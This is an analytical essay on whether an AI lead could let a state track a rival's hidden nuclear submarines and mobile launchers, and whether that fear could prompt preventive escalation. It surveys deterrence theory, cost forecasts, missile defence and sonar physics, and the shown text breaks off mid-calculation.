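# Falling Behind in AI and the Fear of Losing a Nuclear Second Strike

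## What is the fear, and how does it differ from pressure to fire first?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by making the nuclear response too terrible to risk. It depends on the *second strike*, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. The major nuclear powers protect their second strike largely by hiding some of their weapons, in submarines at sea and, in Russia and China, on large mobile trucks. Finding these weapons requires picking out faint signs in enormous amounts of sensor data, which artificial intelligence (AI) is good at. So a nuclear-armed state that falls behind a rival in AI, or loses its AI altogether, has some reason to fear that in some years the rival will be able to find its hidden weapons and destroy them in a single attack, even if its forces are safe today.

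The fear raises the questions of whether it is correct and whether it could lead a state to escalate when nothing forces it to act. The answers can differ because leaders can start a war over a mistaken fear.

### How a second strike deters

To deter a nuclear attack, a state must be able to strike back after one, and owning many weapons does not guarantee that. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this point in 1958 in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US Air Force. He wrote that one outmoded atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many supersonic jets and ballistic missiles. A state could therefore have as many weapons as its rival and still fail to deter it, if the rival could destroy those weapons in a first strike. Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* recounts Wohlstetter's argument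 that the United States would have to spend a great deal of thought and money to keep a force that could retaliate. Many people at the time assumed instead that thermonuclear weapons on both sides produced a stable balance by themselves.

Strategists use the word *survivability* for the chance that enough of a nuclear force survives an attack to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described two competing views of how much is "enough" in an interview released in 2026 by the podcast 80,000 Hours. Most academics hold that even a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the United States. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so it is worth being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons even if some get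 through. This view, called damage limitation, is the reasoning behind *counterforce*, the targeting of an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The most extreme form of counterforce is the *disarming first strike*, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can fire.

The dispute matters to a state that fears for its deterrent. If its rival's leaders think in terms of damage limitation, the deterrent is at risk well before the rival can find every weapon.

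### Forces that hide and forces that do not

A missile silo is a hardened shaft in the ground. It cannot move, and the other side knows where it is, so it relies on concrete and steel for protection. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit. Silos also react faster than any other launch platform, and their communications are the hardest to disrupt.

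By contrast, a *missile submarine* (a submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles, called an SSBN in the literature) is hard to find but easy to destroy once found. The same is true of a *mobile launcher*, a large vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile and moves to avoid detection. Submarines can stay under water for months, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Mobile launcher crews drive in short bursts, at night or under cloud, between tunnels, bridges and camouflage netting.

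The political scientist Keir Lieber argues in *The New Era of Counterforce* that both kinds of protection have weakened, hardening because missiles have become more accurate and concealment because remote sensing has improved so much. A country can estimate how accurate enemy warheads are and work out how well its silos would survive an attack. But the safety of a hidden force depends on what the rival knows, so the country could lose that safety without any change to its submarines or missile trucks, and it might not notice.

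*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates the nuclear forces each state had in January 2026. It does not give separate counts for Russia's newer land-based missiles in silos and those on trucks.

| State | Silo launchers | Mobile launchers | Missile submarines | Warheads in military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
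| United States | 400 | none | 14 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 52, plus part of a further 272 | the rest of the 272 | 13 | 4,400 |
| China | 343, not all loaded | 132 long-range; 300 intermediate-range, about a third with a nuclear role | 6 | 620 |
| Britain | none | none | 4 | 225 |
| France | none | none | 4 | 290 |

All but Britain also have nuclear-capable aircraft. The United States never put missiles on its roads, and Winter-Levy says this is because the public would not have accepted it.

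These states depend on hiding to very different degrees. Britain depends on it entirely, because on a normal day its deterrent is one submarine with about 40 warheads. About 70% of the warheads on deployed US ballistic missiles are at sea, with some 80 or more on each submarine, so an attacker who missed one submarine would leave that many warheads intact. An attacker would have to find Russia's or China's forces at sea and on land at the same time. China also keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the launchers. Kristensen and Korda estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that perhaps 34 were with operational forces in January 2026. China's mobile launchers would need time to arm and scatter before they offered much of a second strike.

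### Three motives for striking

People often confuse several reasons for using force early. These reasons differ in how much time the leader has and what the leader fears.

*Use-it-or-lose-it pressure* works over minutes to days and pushes a leader to fire weapons before they are destroyed. Silos readily create this pressure because many modern missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a separate target. Kristensen and Korda observe that one incoming missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, and that leaders in a crisis may feel pressed to launch before that happens. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades for this reason, and China is developing a similar posture. High alert allows *launch on warning*, which means firing in retaliation when sensors detect an attack, before the attacking warheads land.

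A conventional war could create the same pressure. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons, including some bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took steps to keep the fighting below the nuclear level.

In a *pre-emptive attack*, a leader who believes the enemy is about to strike chooses to strike first. The standard example, which RAND's *Striking First* (2006) also uses, is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Pre-emption can coincide with use-it-or-lose-it pressure, and in a nuclear crisis it probably would. But a leader who pre-empts starts the war, whereas a leader who launches on warning is responding to an attack that has already begun, or to a false alarm.

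A *preventive attack* is an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. According to RAND, the attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, and it doesn't matter who fires first. Its examples are Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The enemy may have no plan to attack. The attacker is concerned with how the two sides' strengths and weaknesses will change by the time the enemy might choose to fight.

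RAND treats pre-emptive and preventive attack as the ends of a continuum, and real cases do fall between them. The difference still matters in practice for nuclear forces, because proof that a rival is not preparing an attack should reassure a leader considering pre-emption. It does much less to reassure a leader with a preventive motive, who can accept that the rival is peaceful now and still worry about what it, or its next government, will be able to do in ten years.

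A state that falls behind in AI has the preventive motive. Its leaders have time to respond, and most declining states have used such time to arm themselves, according to an article on Bismarck and preventive war in Military Strategy Magazine. But some ways of using that time bring back the short-term pressure to fire first. Pimpale expects states that doubt their future deterrent to rely more on launch on warning and to shorten the time for decisions. Fear about the 2030s could therefore leave a leader with ten minutes to decide whether to launch in 2027.

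### The window of vulnerability

A *window of vulnerability* is a period, present or expected, in which a rival could destroy a state's forces, and it ends when the state restores their protection. American strategists argued over one in the 1970s. Both the start and the end can move. Suppose a rival will be able to track a state's current submarines from year 10, and the state will have quieter boats in year 15. The window is five years long. If the quieter boats arrive in year 8 instead, and the rival still cannot track them, the window never opens.

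Winter-Levy, speaking to 80,000 Hours, described the same thing as a race between how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. A window opens if the advantage comes faster, which could happen because AI progress is extremely quick or because a defence ministry is slow. He added that if a state fills the ocean with sensors, its rivals will see the work and respond. But if it only gets much better at analysing data it already collects, they may never find out, and the window could open without their knowledge.

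A nuclear force is *exposed* when a rival can find and track it well enough to destroy it. The phrase "window of opportunity" can be confusing because it refers to two different periods. It can mean the period of exposure, seen from the stronger side, but writers on preventive war use it for the years before exposure, when the weakening state can still act.

### The argument as a chain

The worry that new technology will undo a deterrent is much older than modern AI. In 1959, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* warned that changes in weapons technology might remove the American deterrent. The AI version of this worry is a chain of six links. The *leading state* is the one ahead in AI, and the *lagging state* is its nuclear-armed rival.

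1. The lagging state loses ground in AI.
2. The leading state's advantage lasts.
3. The advantage makes it possible to track hidden nuclear forces.
4. The lagging state cannot restore its cover in time.
5. Exposure would lead to attack or coercion.
6. Acting now looks better than waiting.

The whole argument fails if any one link fails. Even if all of them are fairly likely, the conclusion may not be: if each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the complete chain has a chance of about 26 per cent. (The 80 is an invented number, there only to show the arithmetic.)

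However, leaders act on what they believe, and they may be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the mere impression that a rival can locate one's missiles and submarines might be enough to undermine deterrence. Leaders can therefore feel this fear even if the rival lacks that ability. Conversely, leaders who wrongly believe their forces are well hidden will not feel it, however exposed those forces are.

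Pimpale makes the fullest case for the chain. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, letting a leading state afford surveillance and missile defences on a scale that has always been too expensive. The lagging state would then pay more for each new silo or submarine than its rival pays to defeat it. He argues that exposure is dangerous even if nobody fires, because a state that could credibly threaten to win almost any war would have enormous leverage in every negotiation. And if the lagging state wants to close the gap in AI itself, for instance by sabotage, it has to act before the gap is too wide.

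Each step is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead in AI may not be enough for dominance, and that a large one is hard to keep while competitors can steal models or train their own on the leader's outputs. Restoring concealment may not take long if netting and decoys are enough, but building new submarines would take many years. Britain began building its next class in 2016 and expects the first boat in service in the early 2030s.

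Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and to consider whether he would believe it. Nobody can rehearse a strike on those weapons, which is a good reason to doubt that a leader would order one. It is a weaker reason to doubt that coercion would work, because a threat can work on a government that merely suspects the other side's strike might succeed.

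The last link is the strangest, because the lagging state would be taking a risk now, against a rival whose own second strike is intact, to avoid a risk later. The theory of preventive war deals with when that could make sense. "Acting" also includes non-nuclear options, such as cyber sabotage or bombing the data centres that run the rival's AI.

A hypothetical state has four missile submarines, two of them always at sea, and sixty mobile missile launchers. Its rival loses track of the submarines soon after they leave port and sees the launchers only occasionally. Relations are cool, and neither side has put its forces on alert. The state has lost its supply of advanced chips, and its advisers now forecast that within ten years the rival will be able to track both submarines at sea and nearly all the launchers continuously. Building better submarines will take fifteen years. The advisers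 don't expect an attack this year, and the state's missiles are in no immediate danger, so the forecast is the only reason to do anything drastic. One adviser wants to attack the rival's data centres while the state's missiles can still deter retaliation. Another answers that the rival's missiles work today too, that people have never been very good at predicting sensors ten years ahead, and that the army could start building decoys in the spring.

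## How could a lead in AI become a means of tracking hidden nuclear forces?

A state that leads in AI could use it to find a rival's submarines in two ways. It could extract more information from the data that its satellites, sonar and radio intercepts already collect. Or it could use AI to design and build sensors, drones and satellites so cheaply that it could watch far more of the world. The first approach could be quick and would give a rival little to observe, while the second takes years and puts hardware in orbit that other states can count.

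### More from the same data

Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described the first route using submarines as an example. An AI system would combine faint readings from sonar, detectors that pick up the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and radar satellites that might detect a wake on the surface. It would add intercepted signals and reports from spies, so no single source would have to be good enough to find a submarine alone.

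A hypothetical example shows why it helps to combine different kinds of sensor. Suppose a navy divides a patrol area into 10,000 squares, one of which contains a submarine, and each kind of sensor is ten times more likely to give a suspicious reading over a submarine than over empty sea. After one suspicious reading, the odds that the submarine is in that square are about 1 to 1,000. Suspicious readings from three kinds of sensor bring the odds to about 1 to 10, and a fourth makes them about even. This works only if the sensors make their mistakes independently. If the same storm can cause false readings in three of them, those three readings are little better evidence than one.

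A force's routines can also reveal where it is. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reports a warning from Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). She feared that enemies would use AI to find American forces through patterns in how they operate. In principle, a fuel delivery or a closed road could reveal a mobile launcher that no satellite has photographed.

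Winter-Levy warned that a rival might never learn that the analysis had improved. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a scientific discovery made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside.

The first route is limited because AI cannot recover a signal that the sensors never recorded, and experts dispute how often they record one. Winter-Levy thinks that merging so many kinds of data is extremely hard in itself and that the gains probably have a ceiling. Training the AI is also a problem. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past fifteen years that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, solves any problem where people can measure success, given enough compute and data. But a navy hunting a rival's submarines can seldom measure success, because it doesn't know where they were. It can train the AI on its own submarines, but the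 rival's may behave differently.

AI might instead invent a method that nobody has thought of, which is harder to assess. The leading state could use a better algorithm on old data at once, but a new kind of sensor would have to be built first. Pruet and colleagues cite superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance and can serve as very sensitive magnetic detectors. AI is showing promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

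### Pimpale's case for cheap hardware

Pimpale focuses on the second route. He lists six requirements that an attacker would have to meet at the same time to carry out a disarming first strike. The table lists them alongside the changes he expects, with some details from his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

| The attacker must | What makes this hard | What Pimpale expects |
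|---|---|---|
| Defeat launch on warning | Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive, so the defender has time to fire | Submarines close to the coast can already cut this to about 10 minutes; AI could help to attack or confuse the warning systems |
| Find and destroy missile submarines | They are very stealthy, and each carries many warheads | Radar and laser satellites detect them, and underwater drones follow them |
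| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They disperse and hide when on alert | The same radar satellites find them |
| Destroy all silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | Missiles become more accurate |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Interceptors cost too much | The attacker puts tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo, leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons | Fallout could kill tens of millions | Accurate, very small warheads cut deaths to tens of thousands |

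Pimpale argues that physics does not rule out any of these. Until now, doing all of them on the necessary scale has cost too much.

To explain why, he uses the *cost-exchange ratio*, an idea from Cold War debates about missile defence. It is the amount one side must spend to cancel each extra weapon the other side builds. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The side with the missiles can keep its deterrent by building more of them, because every dollar it spends forces its rival to spend ten. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the side with the interceptors spends only ten cents to cancel each dollar its rival spends on missiles, and the rival can no longer keep its deterrent by building more.

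To judge whether AI could make hardware that much cheaper, Pimpale looks at aerospace, since most of what an attacker needs is missiles, interceptors and satellites. He argues that most of the cost is for mental work, so his forecast does not require better robots. A 2021 article by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. Pimpale also uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to producing what they sell, including the cost of welders and purchased parts as well as engineers.

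Pimpale thinks the purchased parts could also become cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for development and testing, which the maker has to spread over very few units. Military products also cost more because they require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances, though Pimpale notes that an AI system needs clearing only once.

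He bases his forecast of a tenfold fall in costs by the mid-2030s on this. His longer essay sets its scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. He allows two to five years for a state with a sufficient lead in AI to become able to strike, so a state that gained that lead in 2035 would be ready between 2037 and 2040.

### From office work to hardware

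In the interceptor example, the cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and neither side would have the advantage. The example also assumes that every interceptor hits and that the lagging state's costs don't change. But Pimpale expects Russia to use freely available models a few years behind the best, which would make its missiles somewhat cheaper too.

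The company accounts alone don't support a tenfold cost reduction either. Even if AI eliminated the cost of research, development and administration, the two firms would still have their production costs, which are a third to a half of the present total. To bring the total down to a tenth, they would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale answers that parts like the star tracker would get cheaper too. The star tracker is his best evidence, but part of its price is physical testing, and although AI can write the test report, it can't shake the device or put it in a vacuum chamber. The exposure score adds little, because real estate scores about the same as aerospace and few people would infer from this that houses will soon cost a tenth as much.

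The argument also jumps from software to engineering. Pimpale concedes that AI is much less developed in electrical and mechanical design than in programming, and that current models often make mistakes in physical reasoning. He blames a lack of training data, because people rarely write down how everyday objects behave, and expects AI companies to commission the data once that is profitable. His date depends on this expectation, which may well be right.

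Pimpale acknowledges that time is a harder constraint than money, because people still have to run the experiments however capable the AI is. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the time saved by speeding up one part of a job is limited to that part's share of the total. In a ten-year weapons programme, for example, design and analysis might take six years, and testing and construction four. An AI that did all the design and analysis overnight would cut the programme to four years, which would still give a rival time to watch and respond.

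Mass production also causes delays, and Pimpale calls it the main technical uncertainty because factories depend on know-how that workers have never written down. He expects the number of production lines and rocket launches, rather than the speed of design, to determine when a system is ready. These delays make the length of the lead important. He puts the present American lead over China at about seven months, and a rival that far behind would have the same design tools long before the leader finished a project lasting several years. The second route depends on the gap widening, which Pimpale expects to happen as AI companies guard their secrets better and strong AI helps to build stronger AI.

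### What missile defence does for tracking

Without missile defence, an attacker has to find essentially all of its target's nuclear forces. Suppose a state has two missile submarines at sea, and a rival has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one when it strikes. If the two chances are independent, the rival has an 81 per cent chance of destroying both, which leaves a 19 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives to fire back. To cut that risk to 1 per cent, the rival would need a 99.5 per cent chance of locating each submarine.

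If the rival also has a defence that can reliably stop all the missiles from one submarine, its strike fails only if both submarines escape. With the original 90 per cent tracking, the chance of that is 1 per cent. A defence that stops one submarine's missiles only half the time still lowers the risk of retaliation to about 10 per cent. The lagging state's deterrent can therefore weaken without its rival getting better at finding submarines. Pimpale thinks missile defence is what makes the scheme workable.

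The United States has nothing close to this today. Its national missile defence system has 44 interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If misses were independent, firing four interceptors at a warhead would give about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. At that rate, eleven warheads would use up all 44 interceptors, and a single surviving submarine could launch dozens of warheads.

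Pimpale's remedy is a swarm of about 100,000 interceptors in low orbit that would hit missiles in the first minutes of flight, before they release their warheads. The swarm must be this large because each interceptor can reach only nearby launches, and at any moment nearly all the interceptors are too far away. He estimates that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so stopping ten fired from the same place takes 100,000. Submarines are the hardest case because they can launch about one missile a minute. Mobile launchers carry one missile each, so a few missed trucks are easier to deal with than a missed submarine.

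He estimates that the swarm would cost about $20 billion. Half of that would pay for launching 100,000 interceptors, each weighing about a tonne, at $100 per kilogram. Launches now cost about $1,600 per kilogram, but he hopes SpaceX's reusable Starship rocket will bring the price down to $100. The other half would pay for the interceptors themselves, at $100,000 each.

An official estimate for a related project was far higher. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for the US Congress, examined a shield like Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the shield would cost nearly $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with more than 60 per cent going to a constellation of 7,800 space interceptors. The constellation could engage ten targets at once, and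 ten missiles is the bottom of the range that Pimpale gives for one submarine.

Drag from the thin upper atmosphere could also bring these satellites down within about five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so 20 years of cover would take roughly four generations, or some 31,000 interceptors. The total would be over $700 billion, or about $23 million per interceptor, while Pimpale allows $200,000 including launch. The comparison is rough, because the budget office included two decades of upkeep and Pimpale priced a single generation with none. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also stressed how much the official figure depends on assumptions about the number and type of interceptors. Even so, accounting differences can't explain a gap of about a hundredfold. Cheap rockets won't close it either. Analysts quoted by Albon (2025),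 in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, attributed the costs to the interceptors themselves, so AI would have to make those cheap.

Pimpale's argument concerns the few dozen warheads that might remain after a first strike, which some of the scepticism about Golden Dome does not address. The Congressional Budget Office wrote that its notional system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Pimpale agrees that a defence against an intact arsenal is implausible, but a shield that is useless against 1,000 warheads might still be very valuable against 30. The budget office added that the strategic effect would depend on how an adversary perceived the shield and responded. A lagging state might therefore be alarmed by a system that would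 not have worked.

Pimpale accepts that nobody can disguise a large interceptor constellation, and that similar projects in the past led rivals to build more warheads, along with devices to help them get past defences. A rival could work on countermeasures for as long as construction takes, although he thinks the side with better AI would answer each one faster.

Satellites for finding targets are harder for rivals to assess than interceptors. According to Pimpale, the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Rivals will be able to count the satellites but not see how much the image-analysis software has improved. The two routes can therefore combine, with several years of visible construction followed by an improvement in analysis that outsiders do not notice.

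### How fast, and who would know?

The danger to a submarine also depends on how long it has to stay hidden. Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment about the Columbia class, the twelve missile submarines that the United States plans to build. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. The following decade would then bring a century of progress, and the sensors of 2040 would be the ones that planners had expected in about 2130. On the authors' reckoning, before the last of the twelve boats made its first deployment, the science would already be fifty years ahead of what the navy had expected at the end of that boat's life. (That implies retirement around 2080.)

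The paper assumes the factor of ten and offers no evidence that sensing will speed up by that much. It reports a wide split over whether AI will speed up science at all. Microsoft's chief executive has said he wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, while the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down if it helps people make good predictions from wrong theories and so keep those theories for longer. Even if science did speed up, sensors could not be put in the sea faster than factories could make them. But the example does show a mismatch in timescales, because a navy commits to a submarine for decades, and even a doubling in the pace of sensing research would matter over that period.

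There is some evidence that AI research itself has doubled in speed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and that it guessed AI's own contribution explained about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the estimate may not carry over to messier work that is hard to grade.

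If that pace lasts, the software half of Pimpale's forecast could come true before the mid-2030s. The factories and launch pads would still take time to build, so faster AI progress speeds up the first route more than the second. The first route is also worse for a lagging state because it gives less warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld from the public, through redactions, a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Its public risk report from August was little help to outsiders, because METR judged that it understated the acceleration. Testing the released models is also becoming less informative. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in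 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish its main conclusions. A foreign government does not get that kind of access. It most needs to know whether a rival's navy has used AI to find submarines, and the navy would keep that secret even from most of its own officers. The government could spy, or watch for suspicious movements by the rival's ships and aircraft, but if it found nothing, it still could not be sure that its submarines were safe.

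## Can AI find missile submarines?

A government can estimate how much a rival's software could help it find submarines without inspecting that software, because seawater limits what any sensor can record. Light and radar rarely get through more than 100 metres of water and often fade within centimetres, according to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), a study of submarine hunting in a warming ocean. Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, so navies search mainly with sonar. *Passive sonar* only listens, using underwater microphones called hydrophones. *Active sonar* sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, but the pulse also warns the submarine that someone is looking for it.

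### How far a hydrophone can hear

Engineers estimate the range of passive sonar with an equation in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an extra 10 decibels means ten times the power. An array of hydrophones can detect a submarine when

SL − TL − (NL − AG) ≥ DT

| Term | Meaning | How AI could help the searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Source level (SL) | How loud the submarine is, one metre away | It can't, because this depends on the submarine |
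| Transmission loss (TL) | How much the sound fades on its way to the array | Better predictions of the loss would show where to put sensors |
| Noise level (NL) | Background noise from ships, waves and animals | It could recognise some of the noise and remove it |
| Array gain (AG) | The advantage of listening in one direction with many hydrophones | It could combine their signals better, though a short array remains a short array |
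| Detection threshold (DT) | How far the sound must stand out from the remaining noise before the system reports a submarine | It could recognise fainter sounds without raising more false alarms |

Suppose a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, the noise level is 60, the array gain is 25 and the threshold is 5. (These numbers are invented.) The sound can then lose 80 decibels on the way and still reach the threshold. In the simplest model, *spherical spreading*, sound spreads evenly in all directions and the loss in decibels is 20 × log₁₀ of the distance in metres, so a loss of 80 decibels corresponds to 10 kilometres. If AI lowered the threshold by 6 decibels, the sound could lose 86 decibels, and the detection range would double to about 20 kilometres.

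Doubling the range of its sensors would make a large difference to a navy trying to watch 10 million square kilometres of sea, an area about the size of Canada. A sensor that can detect a submarine up to 10 kilometres away in every direction covers 314 square kilometres, so the navy would need about 32,000 of them. A sensor with a range of 20 kilometres covers four times the area, so about 8,000 would be enough.

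The example makes the search look easier than it would be. The circles must overlap to leave no gaps, which adds about a fifth to both totals. Seawater also absorbs sound, slightly at the low frequencies that matter most to passive sonar but strongly at high ones. At 10 kilohertz it absorbs roughly a decibel per kilometre, so the same 6-decibel gain would extend the range from 10 kilometres to only about 13. In shallow water, sound bounces between the surface and the seabed, so it may travel much further or much less far than the simple model predicts.

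Conditions at sea can also change by far more than 6 decibels. Stefanick (2025) reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* that background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. East of Hainan, the island where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. An improved sonar might therefore detect less in a noisy month than the old one did in a quiet month.

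A fast submarine is also easier to detect by sound than a slow one. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of how far away American acoustic sensors could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, the main route from the East China Sea to the Pacific. An array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. A long array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90. The strait is 250 kilometres wide, so even there a navy would need several good arrays to be sure of detecting a slow submarine.

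More sensors also mean more false alarms. Suppose the network checks each of its 8,000 sensors for the sound of a submarine once a minute, and one check in every 100,000 gives a false alarm. That would produce about 115 false alarms a day in a search for perhaps two submarines. The operators could raise the detection threshold, but they would then miss the faint sounds the AI was supposed to catch. Better software eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

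### The 2026 sonar test

The US Navy tested AI of this kind in July 2026 during Rim of the Pacific, a multinational exercise near Hawaii. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes how helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating hydrophones that transmit the sounds they pick up by radio. SensorMAX, a system made by the defence company Lockheed Martin, analysed the sounds and helped the crews identify targets. When a new target appeared, operators on the ground labelled its sound, retrained the model and sent the update to the helicopter.

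According to Lockheed, retraining takes less than five minutes, and a crew can follow eight buoys at once, twice as many as before. Fast retraining could partly make up for the shortage of recordings of rival submarines, since a navy could use a new recording almost as soon as it made one. But someone still has to work out that the sound came from a submarine before labeling it.

The company's figures don't include a detection range, a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, so nobody can use them to fill in the sonar equation. A crew that can follow twice as many buoys can watch twice the area, but doubling each buoy's range would quadruple it. The crew must also know roughly where to drop the buoys. The test is decent evidence that AI can help a helicopter crew already close to a submarine, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can help search an ocean.

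### Quantum sensors, satellites and louder sonar

The broadest recent study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez 2026, *International Security*), examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez found that only one use of these technologies, AI processing of passive sonar, improves detection. He calls that gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, reaches a similar conclusion, and his figures show where each technology falls short.

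Existing magnetic detectors can pick up a submarine from about one kilometre away, and some researchers claim that quantum sensors could do so from six. A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from six times as far away requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Even with that range, a navy would need almost 90,000 sensors to cover 10 million square kilometres.

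Satellites can cover large areas much more easily, and Pimpale's case relies on them. A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake, which can spread to the surface and change the pattern of waves that a radar satellite sees. The United States and the Soviet Union both researched this idea intensively from the 1970s. Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites confirm that radar can reveal a wake in the right conditions, but the chance of detection falls sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. A missile submarine on patrol can stay slow and deep for weeks. Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite radar could reliably detect one without raising many false alarms.

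Pimpale's other satellite sensor is lidar, which fires laser pulses into the water and measures the light that comes back. Stefanick estimates how much laser power this would take. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,000 metres a second and might need three pulses to notice a submarine 10 metres wide, which comes to about 2,000 pulses a second. Each pulse would need about one joule of energy, according to one published model, so the laser would need a power of 2 kilowatts.

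Supplying 2 kilowatts is feasible, but that is enough to scan only a single line beneath the satellite. If each pulse lights a spot 10 metres wide, scanning a strip 10 kilometres wide would take a thousand times as much power, or 2 megawatts. Clouds also block the laser, and they cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

Cheap hardware would solve some of this by making more satellites affordable. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres six hours after a satellite spotted it, and ten times as many satellites would leave much shorter gaps between passes. Satellites can also send home far more raw data than underwater sensors can, so software could look for a faint moving pattern across many images instead of judging each one separately, which generally works better on weak signals. This is the most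 promising version of Pimpale's idea. However, each image must still contain some trace of the submarine, and nobody has publicly demonstrated that satellite images can capture a trace of a slow, deep one.

Active sonar has become more important as submarines have become quieter. But a submarine can generally detect the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the echo, so it has a chance to leave. Stefanick thinks highly of networks that put the transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others. He expects them to be most useful to a navy guarding its own waters, where it can lay cables, replace equipment and transmit freely.

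In the published work on AI for passive sonar that Stefanick reviewed, neural networks worked best when combined with ocean physics and older signal processing, and they still got worse as the submarine's sound sank into the noise. Detection ranges appear to have shrunk for years because submarines have become quieter faster than sonar has improved. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other. Newer AI may well do better than the systems in his early 2025 review, but making a submarine another 6 decibels quieter would cancel a 6-decibel gain in the software.

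### Finding one submarine and tracking all of them

A navy that detects a submarine knows where it was at one moment, but a disarming first strike requires knowing the positions of all or nearly all the submarines at sea at the same time.

Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines would take to search 3 million square kilometres of sea for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. He assumes, in the hunters' favour, that they know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms, and face no opposition. At 10 kilometres an hour, each hunter searches 200 square kilometres an hour, so two of them would take 63 days to cover one target's area of 600,000 square kilometres.

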